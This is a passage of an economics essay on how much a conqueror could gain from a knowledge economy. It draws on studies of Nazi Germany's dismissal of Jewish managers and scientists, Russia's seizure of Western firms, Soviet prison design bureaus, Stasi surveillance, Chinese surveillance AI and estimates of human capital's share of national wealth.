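Researchers collected the names of the senior managers of all 655 German firms listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange in 1932 and matched them with more than 240,000 daily share prices from 1929 to 1943. People of Jewish origin were 0.8 percent of the population but held 15.8 percent of the senior positions. Their share of these positions fell by about a third in 1933 and was practically zero by 1938. No law forced private firms to dismiss Jewish employees before 1938, but many did so anyway. Deutsche Bank, for example,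 had forced out its chief executive, Oscar Wassermann, by June 1933.

Firms often dismiss managers because business is bad, so comparing each firm before and after a dismissal could have been misleading. The economists therefore compared firms by the share of their managers who were Jewish in 1932, before the persecution began. The 408 firms with at least one Jewish manager lost 22 percent of their senior managers on average. Their share prices fell by about 10 percent relative to those of the 247 firms with none, and the gap remained in 1943, when the data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5 percent, and the return on assets (yearly profit as a share of everything the firm owns) fell by 4.1 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the loss in share values came to 1.8 percent of Germany's national product.

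After the departures, share prices fell only at firms where Jewish managers had made up a large part of the university-educated managers or had held a large part of the firm's seats on other companies' boards. Firms that lost mainly experienced managers saw no fall. Managers with graduate degrees in science and engineering mattered only in industries that used those subjects, while those with graduate degrees in social science mattered in every industry.

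The main doubt is whether share prices fell because of the dismissals or because investors avoided firms that the regime disliked. Huber and colleagues found that the effect was still large among firms that the Nazi government favoured, and that it did not change when they allowed for boycotts of shops or for large Jewish shareholders. They also found that shares in firms that the public regarded as Jewish fell only after 1935 and had recovered by 1943, after non-Jews had taken over all of these firms. Shares in the firms that had lost managers did not recover.

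Investors soon stopped worrying about firms that had changed owners under duress, probably because the persecution of those firms ended with the takeover. But they kept discounting firms that had lost skilled people. Huber and colleagues conclude that these firms could not adequately replace those people, even though the government was stable and German managers had ten years to do so.

On the other hand, a firm that lost more than a fifth of its senior managers kept about nine tenths of its share price, so someone who seized it would still have had most of its value. A foreign occupier might lose a much larger share of the managers, and many engineers and scientists, but the study covers only senior managers and cannot show the effect of so large a loss. It also compares affected firms with unaffected ones, so it would miss any damage common to all German firms.

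### The Saatchi case

Skilled people can do more harm to a firm by leaving together than by leaving one at a time. *In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales 2000) uses the British advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi as an example. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of share options for himself. American fund managers, who controlled 30 percent of the shares, were angry because the share price had done badly for years, and the shareholders voted the package down. Saatchi left, and several senior executives resigned soon afterwards. Chicago Booth reports that one of them wrote in his resignation letter that the company had left him.

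With Maurice's brother Charles, they founded a rival agency, which soon won some of the old firm's most important clients. The old firm suffered badly and later changed its name to Cordiant. Zingales thought the fund managers had mistaken the old agency for a traditional company, whose owners control it by controlling its buildings and machines. In terms of the bargaining example, the old agency's equipment was worth very little alone, and the executives had an excellent alternative.

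Zingales thought that such firms were becoming common. He cited a finding that 71 percent of the companies on a list of fast-growing young American firms were founded by people who had copied or adapted an idea from their previous job. Still, most employees do not leave and take the business with them. He and the economist Raghuram Rajan argued that a firm keeps its people by making them more productive together than apart. Chicago Booth's account uses the example of a stockbroker, who starts with names of possible clients supplied by the firm. After a few years the clients trust the broker more than the firm. But the broker has also come to rely on colleagues who pass on tips and answer questions quickly, and would lose that help by leaving.

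A conqueror could benefit from these ties, because an engineer who leaves alone loses the team that made the skill valuable, and that may be enough to make the engineer stay. If the whole team leaves, however, the conqueror has only the office. The Saatchi executives could leave as a group because they were free to start a rival and had clients willing to follow them. Under an occupier they might have had neither. Their case shows how much damage skilled people can do to an owner in peacetime, but it is little evidence of how many would manage it after a conquest.

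### Foreign firms in Russia since 2022

Russia's treatment of Western companies after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a more recent test of what a state gets when it takes over a firm. The businesses were in Russia and most of the staff were Russians who stayed in their jobs, so the state had no hostile population to control. It mainly lost what the foreign parent companies had supplied, such as designs, brands, parts and money for new investment.

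Companies that wanted to sell needed official permission, and from the end of 2022 they generally had to sell for no more than half of the assessed value. In April 2023 President Putin gave the state property agency the power to take over the management of firms from countries that Russia considered unfriendly.

The French carmaker Renault left Russia early, in May 2022. It sold its stake of about 68 percent in AvtoVAZ, which makes Lada cars, to a Russian state research institute, reportedly for one rouble. It kept an option to buy the stake back within six years and wrote off about 2.2 billion euros on its Russian business.

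AvtoVAZ relied on imported parts and halted production for much of that spring. In June it started making a simplified version of its Granta without airbags or anti-lock brakes, after the government relaxed the safety rules. It dropped the XRAY, a model based on a Renault design, and did not resume making the larger Vesta until 2023. Lada sales in Russia fell from about 350,000 cars in 2021 to roughly half that in 2022, then recovered to about 325,000 in 2023 and more than 430,000 in 2024.

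Measured in cars sold, the loss was large in the first year and had disappeared by the third. But sales figures overstate AvtoVAZ's recovery, because most of its Western, Japanese and Korean competitors had left the market and a car without airbags is worth less than one with them. In September 2025 the company moved to a four-day week because demand had weakened. Renault's former factory in Moscow, which went to the city government, revived the Soviet brand Moskvich and began assembling cars of Chinese design. Replacing one foreign partner with another is easier for a state that still has friendly industrial countries.

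Food and drink companies had less to replace. In July 2023 the Russian state took control of Baltika, the brewer owned by Denmark's Carlsberg, and of the Russian dairy business of the French company Danone. Carlsberg had signed an agreement to sell Baltika weeks earlier. Both businesses kept running. Making and selling beer and yoghurt requires recipes that a firm can write down, ingredients mostly available in Russia, and brands that customers know. Baltika and Danone's Prostokvashino were already Russian brands.

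Carlsberg cancelled Baltika's licences to make its international brands in October 2023. The next month the Russian authorities arrested two Baltika executives, who Carlsberg said had done nothing wrong. The theory of the firm leaves out this kind of pressure, and the arrests would have warned other managers. In December 2024 Carlsberg sold Baltika for about $320 million to a company owned by two long-serving Baltika employees. Danone had said in 2022 that leaving Russia could cost it up to 1 billion euros in write-offs. It sold its business there earlier in 2024 to a Russian dairy company for 17.7 billion roubles, about $190 million.

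These prices measure what the foreign owners recovered, not what the businesses could earn for their new owners. A seller who needs the government's permission accepts a low price, and the buyer gets a working brewery or dairy at a discount. On this evidence, seizing a firm with simple products and a willing workforce can be profitable. But none of the three companies has a counterpart that stayed under foreign ownership in the same conditions, so nobody can say how much they would have produced without the takeover.

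The loss of investment may take longer to appear. Brooks drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that an outside invader is the ruler least able to convince investors that it will not confiscate their property, because it usually plans for the short term and no local institution can restrain it. Russia was acting on its own territory, but foreign companies have seen it take over a brewer that was already leaving the country. Some will now demand higher returns before investing there, and others will not invest at all. Production figures from existing factories do not measure this loss.

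## Making skilled people work under an occupier

Brooks thought that a conqueror would gain less than it hoped from a knowledge economy, even if it closed the border and nobody went on strike or sabotaged anything. His reasons were that skilled work is hard to supervise and new ideas need investors. The bargaining example assumed instead that frightened engineers would work as well as free ones under these conditions.

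### Effort that nobody can see

An overseer can watch a field hand or a worker on a simple assembly line and judge how much each is doing. But Brooks noted that a supervisor often cannot tell whether an engineer is idling or thinking about a hard problem, a situation economists call hidden action.

Threats work less well when an occupier cannot see how hard people work. In an invented example, an engineer has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem in a given month if he tries and a 20 percent chance if he does not. Trying is as unpleasant to him as a penalty of 6. If the occupier could see effort, a penalty slightly above 6 for idleness would be enough to make the engineer try. But it sees only results, and trying reduces the chance of failure by 30 percentage points. The penalty for a month without a result therefore has to be at least 20, because 30 percent of 20 is 6. An engineer who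 tries every month still fails half the time, so he receives an average penalty of 10 a month. This gives him good reason to choose easy problems and hide failed experiments.

Paying 20 for each success would give the same incentive without this side effect, but it would cost the occupier 10 a month for each engineer who tries. The occupier can also distinguish engineers who try from idle ones more easily by judging them over a longer period. Over a year, those who try solve six problems on average, and idle ones solve fewer than three. An occupier who expects to stay for decades can judge engineers much as an ordinary employer does.

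Brooks conceded that a conqueror does not have to supervise an economy closely, but most have done so to prevent shirking, to stop factories from supplying a resistance movement, and to ensure that the goods are useful to them. He cited management research which found that firms with centralized hierarchies innovate less, and other work suggesting that states that direct their economies in detail also innovate less. He also quoted the political scientist Robert Bates, who observed that Soviet growth rates were comparable to capitalist ones in the middle of the century, when machinery mattered more than skill, and that central direction worked less and less well as skill became more important.

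None of this research is about occupations, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size. Brooks did not think monitoring skilled workers would be impossible or would take up all of a conqueror's attention.

### Who pays for new ideas

Brooks's argument about risk capital, meaning money for projects that may well fail, draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989). They argued that the more likely a ruler is to change property rights for its own benefit, the less investors expect to earn and the less they invest. A promise to respect property does little good unless rules prevent the ruler from breaking it. An invader is in the worst position to make such a promise believable, for the reasons Olson gave.

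The risk of confiscation matters more for research than for farming because research takes longer to earn a return. Investors who want 5 percent a year and see a 10 percent chance each year that the occupier will confiscate everything would need a return of about 17 percent, compounded, for each year they wait.

| Time until an investment of 100 pays | Payoff needed if property is safe | Payoff needed under the occupier |
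|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 105 | 117 |
| 8 years | 148 | 343 |

A merchant who finances one harvest needs a payoff about 11 percent larger than before. The backer of a new drug needs a payoff more than twice as large as before, which few projects offer.

A conqueror can replace the missing investors' money with capital from its own economy, which leaves less to invest at home. It can also borrow abroad, probably at high interest because lenders will doubt that it will repay. Brooks treated both as costs, and a rich state can bear them for a few projects it cares about. In the formula for the annual gain, the conqueror accepts a higher a, the cost of holding the territory, to keep d, the lost share of output, from growing.

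### Threats and rewards

Slave owners faced the problem of unwilling workers on a large scale, and they did not treat all slaves alike. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explained the differences by the kind of work. Some tasks are unpleasant but simple. They mainly need effort, and an overseer can easily see whether anyone is slacking. Other tasks mainly need care, and go wrong if the worker is inattentive or indifferent to the result. Inflicting pain is a cheap way to get effort, but it also makes people anxious and resentful, and therefore worse at careful work. Owners who needed care relied on ordinary rewards instead.

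Gang labour on plantations is the clearest case of work that depends on effort. According to the National Humanities Center, planters split cultivation into simple tasks that they could supervise closely, and field hands worked in step under an overseer or driver who carried a whip. In Rome, by contrast, slaves worked as doctors, teachers and business managers, and many could hope to earn their freedom. Fenoaltea used the model to explain how owners managed slaves, and when they freed them, in mining, industry, farming and services in both the ancient world and the Americas.

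The model implies that an occupier who runs a laboratory like a plantation will get little from it. It also implies that an occupier could get careful work by rewarding people who cannot leave, as Roman slave owners did. The occupier could use force only to keep engineers from emigrating, and pay them well for what they produce. The engineers would have to trust the occupier to pay, as investors would, but the occupier can earn the engineers' trust more easily by paying them every month.

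### Engineers in Stalin's prisons

The Soviet Union coerced its own specialists in a similar way. From around 1930 the secret police ran prison laboratories and design bureaus, which prisoners called *sharashki*. According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, the Bolsheviks distrusted specialists trained before the revolution but still needed their experience. They accused them of sabotage and put them to work in custody.

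Soviet police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in 1937. In a prison bureau in Moscow he led the team that designed the Tu-2 bomber, which first flew in January 1941. Another team of prisoners there, under Vladimir Petlyakov, had designed a high-altitude fighter, and in 1940 the government gave them about six weeks to turn it into a dive bomber. The resulting Pe-2 became one of the main Soviet aircraft of the war, and factories built more than 11,000. The authorities freed Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. The aviation writer C. V. Glines concludes that prison did not stifle Tupolev's genius. Shevyrin's *Unknown Pages of Scientists' Courts Special Design Offices* credits prisoners in the Molotov region, in the Urals, with making important defence inventions during the war despite brutal interrogations and years of captivity.

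These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can force people to be creative. Several features of the bureaus made the results possible, and an occupier could copy some of those features. Aircraft are easy to test, so the air force could measure a bomber's speed, range and load without knowing how hard its designers had worked. This largely removed the problem of hidden effort. A successful design could also win the prisoners' release, while the alternative to working in a bureau was a labour camp. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, came to Tupolev's bureau after months at a gold mine in the Soviet Far East had nearly killed him. His position was close to the last row of the earlier table, where the penalty for refusing is so severe that engineers lose their bargaining power. The police also kept teams together or rebuilt them, so designers had colleagues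 who understood their work.

The prisoners also had a motive that a foreign conqueror could not supply. Lateral's account stresses that everyone understood the need to catch up with the capitalist countries and later to defeat Hitler, so many of the designers presumably wanted the bombers to work. French or British engineers designing bombers for an occupier would have wanted them to fail.

Prison science did worse when administrators could not check its results as easily as they could see whether an aeroplane flew. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016), a study of newly declassified archives, found that the constraints of the camps distorted the research of prisoner scientists, who had to produce work that their administrators found agreeable.

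The arrests that filled the bureaus also did damage outside them. In 1938 the police shot the aircraft designer Konstantin Kalinin and Georgy Langemak, one of the main developers of the rockets that Soviet troops later called Katyusha. Others spent years felling trees or mining before anyone used their skills. Historians can't compare the aircraft that the prisoners designed with those they would have designed if the police had left them alone. The famous bureaus are also the successful ones, so they probably make forced research look better than it usually was.

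A conqueror could probably run a few bureaus where specialists work on designs ordered by the state, much as the Soviet Union put German scientists to work on its territory after 1945. Running a whole economy of software firms, hospitals and consultancies this way seems much harder, because the government would need a test for every product and a reward for every worker.

### Forbidding information or watching its users

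Van Evera thought that an occupier had to choose between political control and a productive modern economy. Liberman replied that bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computerized data banks are more useful for surveillance than for revolt, and that better transport and communications make it easier to punish resistance. He added that people who no longer farm depend on wages for their food, so an occupier can tell them to work or starve. Brooks found the point about surveillance persuasive.

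Van Evera and Liberman imagined different police methods. Van Evera's occupier bans photocopiers, while Liberman's allows them and records what people copy, so offices keep working. China has since grown very fast while censoring the press and blocking many foreign websites. This is evidence against the strongest version of Van Evera's claim, though China's government is not a foreign one. Surveillance may still harm an economy if people who know they are being watched stop trusting each other.

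Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, looked for this harm in East Germany. In the 1980s the Stasi, its secret police, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, ordinary citizens who reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. The informers who did the spying made up 0.38 percent of the population in the average county, with a range of 0.12 to 1.03 percent across counties.

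The economists had to separate the effect of the spying from whatever had led the Stasi to spy more in some places. East Germany's central government held almost all power, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, so counties on either side of a district border were much alike except in the number of informers. The economists compared such pairs, using only the part of each county's informer share predicted by the average for the rest of its district. The paired counties had not differed systematically in voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. The economists then followed people who had lived in these counties in 1989 through two decades of surveys after German reunification.

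Trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower in counties with one standard deviation more informers (0.14 percentage points, or more than a third of the average). Former residents of these counties earned 84 euros a month less, about 5 percent, spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to become self-employed. Lower education levels explained much of the economic loss, and the effects on trust appeared before the economic ones. The first version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also reported fewer patents per person, but the revised version does not include patents among its main results.

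This is good evidence that surveillance by informers does lasting harm, because the comparison rules out many other explanations. The size of the harm is a weaker objection to Liberman's argument. If the effect were the same at every level of surveillance, removing all of the average county's informers would raise incomes by very roughly 15 percent, though no county in the data had few enough informers to check this. In the worked example, by contrast, the rich economy had to lose 82 percent of its output before farmland was the better prize. Lichter and colleagues also measured incomes in a market economy after the Stasi had gone, so their results do not show what surveillance cost the East German state at the time, or what the state saved by preventing strikes and protests. A foreign occupier might get worse results, since people would have even less reason to trust its officials.

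Cameras do not require anyone to betray a friend, so they may do less harm to trust. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that cameras can even help some firms. They combined records of political unrest in China with government contracts and the software that facial-recognition companies registered. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

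After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition technology and high-resolution cameras. To test whether these worked, the economists looked at weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. This weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology. Police forces that bought it also hired fewer new staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which bears on Brooks's point about the cost of oversight.

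The companies gained as well. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. The economists found no sign that other firms lost out. An earlier paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), suggests that companies gain because police contracts give them access to huge amounts of video, and software trained on it can also serve shops. Over three years, companies whose contracts came from places with many cameras released about two more commercial products than those whose contracts came from places with few.

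These results support Liberman's argument for an industry that sells surveillance. They are weak evidence about drug companies or universities, which sell nothing to the police and may be harmed by surveillance. Beraja and colleagues also note that most of the new products were small improvements on existing technology, and they do not claim that China's political stability or its AI industry depends mainly on this relationship.

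They also suggest that a government which keeps needing a company's products can more credibly promise not to seize it. This partly answers North and Weingast's problem, but only for companies the government needs. They compare this to Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry, where undemocratic states also paid for innovations that strengthened them. Tupolev's bureau fits the same pattern. An occupier would therefore find skilled work easiest to obtain in weapons and policing, where it is the customer and can test what it gets. Those fields may be a small part of a rich country's output, but Brooks was concerned with the conqueror's relative power, and they add more to that power than their share of output suggests.

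## Human and intangible capital as a share of national wealth

Brooks's theory applies to economies that depend mainly on skill and knowledge. Several organisations have estimated how much of a country's wealth consists of these. Their estimates are large but depend heavily on the method, and none measures how much an invader could take.

### The World Bank's estimates

Wealth here means the value of all assets that will produce future income. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* gives the latest estimates, covering 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. It divides wealth into produced capital (machines, buildings, urban land and intellectual property), natural capital (farmland, forests, fish, oil and minerals), human capital, and net foreign assets (what residents own abroad minus what foreigners own in the country). In 2020, human capital made up 60 percent of the world's wealth,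 produced capital 32 percent and natural capital 8 percent.

| Human capital as a percentage of total wealth | 1995 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 44.3 | 54.3 |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 52.8 | 60.9 |
| High-income countries in the OECD | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| High-income countries outside the OECD | 60.8 | 64.9 |

Human capital is the largest asset in rich countries, as the argument requires, but it is also half the wealth of the poorest ones. The World Bank counts all earnings from work, so a farm labourer who never went to school has human capital too. Rich and poor countries differ much more in human capital per person than in its share of wealth. In 2020 it was about $331,000 per person in high-income OECD countries and $5,200 in low-income ones.

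Countries also differ in how much of their wealth is land and minerals. In an earlier edition, with data to 2014, the World Bank (2018) put natural capital at nearly half of wealth in low-income countries. PortCalls' *World Bank global wealth rose inequality remains* reported a share of 3 percent in OECD countries. This supports Kaysen's claim that wealth has shifted from land to people.

The shift seems to have stopped in the richest countries, however. Between 1995 and 2020, human capital's share of wealth fell slightly in high-income OECD countries and from 69 to 62 percent in North America. The World Bank attributes the slowdown in these countries to technological change, stagnating wages and ageing populations. By this measure, rich countries depend no more on their people now than when Brooks was writing.

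Regional averages are a poor guide to particular countries. The World Bank groups Ukraine and Russia with Europe and Central Asia, where human capital was 63 percent of wealth in 2020, but Germany, France and the United Kingdom hold much of that region's wealth. The figure also predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Gulf states are grouped with the Middle East and North Africa, where the share was 55 percent, but that region also includes much poorer countries with little oil.

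### Putting a price on a working life

The Bank's method comes from the economists Dale Jorgenson and Barbara Fraumeni, and treats a person's skill as an asset worth the income it will bring in. The Bank uses household surveys to estimate earnings by age, sex and education. It scales these earnings up to match the national accounts, which include benefits and the income of the self-employed. It then adds up what each kind of worker can expect to earn until age 65, allowing for the chance of dying earlier. It assumes that a woman of 30 will earn at 50 what women of 50 with the same education earn today.

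The Bank discounts future earnings by 4 percent for each year of delay, because money that arrives later is worth less than money now. Finally, it multiplies the discounted earnings of each kind of worker by the number of such workers in the country. The total leaves out unpaid work at home and the benefit that educated people bring to others.

Estimates of human capital depend heavily on the discount rate. If a worker earns a constant 50,000 a year for 30 years, those earnings are worth about 0.86 million today at a discount rate of 4 percent. If wages grow by about 1.5 percent a year, the net discount rate falls to about 2.5 percent, and the same career is worth 1.05 million. The last column below assumes that the country also has 600,000 of other assets for each worker.

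| Net discount rate | Value of the career | Human capital's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.50 million | 71 percent |
| 2.5 percent | 1.05 million | 64 percent |
| 4 percent | 0.86 million | 59 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.47 million | 44 percent |

The other assets stay the same in every row because most are produced capital, which the Bank values by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation. So the published shares compare people's future income with the past cost of machines and buildings.

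Earlier editions of the World Bank's wealth report included forecasts of wage growth, but the 2024 edition assumes none. *Human Capital* (Karakulah, Lange and Naikal 2021), a chapter of the previous edition, put human capital at 64 percent of the world's wealth in 2018, compared with 60 percent for 2020 in the new edition. Part of that fall is probably due to the new assumption.

The estimates for high-income countries outside the OECD, a group that includes the Gulf oil exporters, changed far more. The World Bank's 2021 edition put their human capital at 34 percent of wealth in 2018, while the 2024 edition puts it at 65 percent in 2020. The two groups may not contain exactly the same countries, and the Bank has also revised how it values oil, gas and minerals. But these economies could not have shifted from relying mostly on oil to relying mostly on skill in two years. The estimates therefore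 do not show whether human capital or natural resources make up more of a Gulf state's wealth. The figure for OECD countries is more stable, at 64 percent in the older edition and 60.5 percent in the newer one.

The last row of the table is closer to a conqueror's point of view. A conqueror that sees a 5 or 6 percent chance each year of losing the territory should discount future income at about 10 percent. At that rate, a career is worth little more than half of the Bank's value, because the work is spread over thirty years. The discount doesn't affect machines that the conqueror can ship home at once.

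### Spending on software, designs and organisation

Some knowledge belongs to firms as intangible assets, which are productive assets without physical form, such as software, data, designs, brands and ways of organising work. National accounts have long treated much of the spending on them as a running cost, like electricity. In 2005 and 2009 the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel proposed counting such spending as investment whenever a firm spends money now to produce more in later years. They added design, brands, staff training and organisation-building to the research and software that official statisticians were beginning to count.

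The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and Luiss Business School in Rome use this framework. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights 2026* covers 29 economies that produce 57 percent of world output. In 2025 they invested more than $10 trillion in intangibles, or 12.8 percent of their combined output, compared with 11.8 percent for buildings, machines and other physical assets. Since 2008 intangible investment has grown by 3.5 percent a year after inflation, and physical investment by about 1 percent.

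The United States invests 15.6 percent of its output in intangibles and 10.3 percent in physical assets. France, the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands also invest more in intangibles, but Japan put 11.5 percent of its output into intangibles and 15.3 percent into physical assets in 2024. In Latvia, which borders Russia, physical investment is still more than twice as large as intangible investment. WIPO's estimates cover 29 economies, which do not include Ukraine, Russia or Taiwan, and it is still working on estimates for China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

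About 62 percent of intangible investment is missing from official statistics, so economists have to estimate it, sometimes by rules of thumb. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, for example, counted a fifth of managers' pay as spending on organisational capital. Organisational capital is the largest category, at over 30 percent of intangible investment in 2023, so the total is less certain than figures with a decimal point suggest. Managers' pay also counts towards human capital, so adding WIPO's figures to the World Bank's would count some of it twice.

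WIPO measures what firms spend in a year, while the World Bank measures what a country has accumulated. If a country spends 15 a year on software that lasts five years and 10 a year on buildings that last fifty, its buildings will eventually be worth much more than its software. Spending on intangibles is high partly because they go out of date quickly. This supports Brooks's argument about lost investment, since a conquered economy that stopped renewing its software and designs would soon be working with obsolete ones, while its buildings would stand for decades.

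### What is left over in share prices

Ocean Tomo, part of the consulting firm J.S. Held, estimates the intangible assets of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, by subtracting the companies' net physical assets from their total market value. By this method, intangibles made up 17 percent of the companies' value in 1975, and the share has risen greatly since. WIPO's *The Value of Corporate Intangible Assets Worldwide* puts intangibles at 91.8 percent for the top 15 American firms.

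When intangible capital is calculated by subtraction, the result includes patents and skilled teams, but also the effects of monopoly profits, low interest rates and investors' hopes. Suppose a company is worth 100 on the stock market and owns factories worth 20, so its intangible share is 80 percent. If the stock price halves, the intangible share falls to 60 percent, and if the price doubles, it rises to 90 percent, even though the company may have the same engineers and designs.

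The Armchair Trader's *Intangible assets reaching record valuation levels says Brand Finance* reports that the intangible share of Danish company value, as estimated by the consultancy Brand Finance, fell from 82 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025. It fell mainly because the drug company Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic, had lost two thirds of its value. Some of that loss was real, because competitors had weakened the company's position, but Danish chemists still knew how to make drugs.

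In 2006 and 2011, the World Bank estimated human capital as part of what remained after it subtracted produced and natural capital from total wealth. It later switched to the lifetime-income method, partly because an error in any of the other figures ended up in the remainder.

A residual from share prices is a particularly poor measure of what a conqueror would lose or gain. Share prices reflect the profits owners expect under the present laws, including profits earned abroad. An invasion might wipe out most of that value in a day while the factories and staff kept working.

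### Dependence on people is not immunity from tax

A conqueror can tax an engineer's earnings even though it cannot own the engineer's skill. Governments of rich countries already raise much of their revenue by taxing earnings. Wages there are easier to tax than a peasant's crop because employers record them and often deduct the tax before paying workers. The World Bank measures human capital as the value of future earnings, so an occupier that kept the payroll system running could in principle tax all of it.

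If the worker in the example keeps earning 50,000 and the occupier takes 30 percent, it collects 15,000 a year, worth about 0.26 million over the career at the Bank's discount rate. Human capital per person differs so much between rich and poor countries that, at the same tax rate, the average person in a high-income OECD country would have to lose more than 98 percent of lifetime earnings to yield as little revenue as the average person in a low-income country. These figures leave out the cost of holding the territory, which is probably higher where wages are higher.

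Richer people can give up a larger part of their income and still live. Someone who earns 50,000 and needs 15,000 for essentials could lose up to 70 percent of it, while someone who earns 1,000 and needs 800 could lose only 20 percent. Taxes as high as 70 percent would discourage work and drive people abroad. However large its share of national wealth, human capital protects a country only if people leave or work less, or if the occupier has to spend heavily to prevent this.

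The human share of wealth also doesn't measure how much output would fall if people left. In the bargaining example, engineers with no other job received 35 percent of the factory's output, but their departure would have destroyed 70 percent of it. The share can also overstate the loss when workers are easy to replace. An occupier of an oil state could bring in other people to run many of its services, even though the wages of those who left had counted as human capital. So d, the share of output lost in the account of gains from conquest, may be higher or lower than the human share of wealth.

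Firms' intangible assets also differ in how much they depend on people. Software, data, designs and research results are at least partly stored in files, which an occupier can copy. By WIPO's figures, research, software and databases, and design made up about half of intangible investment in 2023. Organisational capital and brands made up most of the rest. These are harder to take, because an organisation consists of people who work together and a brand is worth little if customers abroad refuse to buy it.

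Some of the intangible assets that an occupier could copy would be gone before it arrived, as the money in Kuwait's banks was in 1990, because a firm can move its files abroad and lock the local copies in minutes. Spies and hackers can also copy files without a war, so conquest adds only the files they can't reach. The owners also keep their own copies, so a conqueror that takes a design from a multinational firm may learn to make the product but will have to compete with the firm's factories in other countries.

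## Flight of skilled people after conquest, revolution and repression

Land stays where it is when an army captures it, but people can leave and take what they know with them. An occupier can therefore tax an engineer's earnings only while the engineer stays. Rosecrance thought this difference between land and people had changed what states want. In a passage quoted in Hudson Institute's *How COIN Is Premodern*, he wrote that poorer countries still covet territory because their goods come from the land, but that where capital, labour and information can move, "no land fetish remains".

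Brooks accepted the point but doubted that it protects a country much. He thought that few citizens of a conquered country could get out, although the most skilled often have the best access to international transport. A conqueror who struck quickly and closed the borders could keep most of the skilled from leaving too. He wrote that if mobility were the only difference between knowledge economies and older ones, Liberman would probably be right that knowledge economies are no less profitable to conquer.

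### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933, and within about ten years Germany had lost many of its scientists and, through Allied bombing of university buildings, many of its laboratories. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing was a response to a department's performance, so Waldinger (2016) could use them in *Bombs, brains, and science* to compare the value of people with that of buildings.

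A department that lost 10 percent of its human capital produced 0.2 standard deviations less research (a standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ), and its output was still lower in the long run. A 10 percent loss of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered from it. Losing the leading scientists did the most harm.

The comparison supports the view that a research system's people are harder to replace than its facilities, as the lasting fall in value of German firms that dismissed Jewish managers also suggests. But laboratories rely much more on expensive equipment now than in the 1930s, so losing a building may do more damage today. The scientists also lost their posts because the government wanted them gone, whereas a conqueror who wanted research would presumably try to keep them. The study measures what would happen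 if that attempt failed.

### Who escaped from Nazi Germany

Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Persecution and Escape*, reconstructed the careers of all 1,370 Jewish academics who lost their posts in Germany, and located 1,327 of them in each of the important years. About half had emigrated by the start of 1935, 74 percent by the start of 1939, and 81 percent by the start of 1945. Among all German Jews, 31 percent had emigrated by 1939 and 51 percent by 1945. Two thirds of the academics who emigrated went to the United States or the United Kingdom.

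American immigration law partly explains the gap between the academics and everyone else. The United States limited immigration from each country but exempted university teachers who had a post waiting. To get such a post, a scholar needed somebody abroad who could vouch for their work.

Becker and colleagues measured how much such contacts helped. For each academic, they counted the Jewish colleagues in the same subject and city before 1933 who had emigrated by the start of 1935. Ten more of these early émigrés raised a person's chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5 percentage points. Sociable or talented people might have had more contacts and also found jobs abroad more easily, so the economists made a second estimate based only on when colleagues were dismissed. The 1933 dismissals exempted some Jewish academics until 1935, so some people's colleagues had to look for work abroad earlier than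 others'. The second estimate was very similar to the first.

The contacts mattered more in the humanities and social sciences than in medicine and the natural sciences, where strangers can judge a person's research more easily. Richard Courant, a Göttingen mathematician who moved to Cambridge and then to New York University, found his colleague Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge. He later helped John get a permanent post in Kentucky and brought him to New York. Former neighbours who had emigrated made no difference to the academics, although other research found that they helped German Jews in general.

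The Nazi government allowed Jews to leave until 1941 but used a "flight tax" to take their property when they did. By October 1941 it had banned emigration and was deporting people to death camps. The economist Robert Liefmann had an offer from New York University, but the Nazis had deported him to a camp in southern France in 1940, and he died before he could take up the offer.

These are probably among the highest rates of skilled flight on record, and they can give a rough upper limit for the effect of flight alone on an economy. If one worker in ten is highly skilled and produces three times as much as each of the others, skilled workers account for a quarter of output. The last two rows below use hypothetical departure rates.

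| | Skilled workers who leave | Other workers who leave | Workers lost | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates for German Jewish academics and German Jews by 1939 | 74 percent | 31 percent | 35 percent | 42 percent |
| Moderate flight, mostly of the skilled | 25 percent | 5 percent | 7 percent | 10 percent |
| Conqueror closes the border early | 2 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |

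Even the loss in the first row is far below the 82 percent at which the rich economy was worth no more to a conqueror than the farming one. People rarely flee at the rate in that row unless their lives are in danger, and a conqueror does not usually persecute the whole population. But the table assumes that those who stay produce as much as before. If they depend on the people who left, as the factory depended on its engineers in the bargaining example, the loss could be several times larger.

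### What the receiving countries gained

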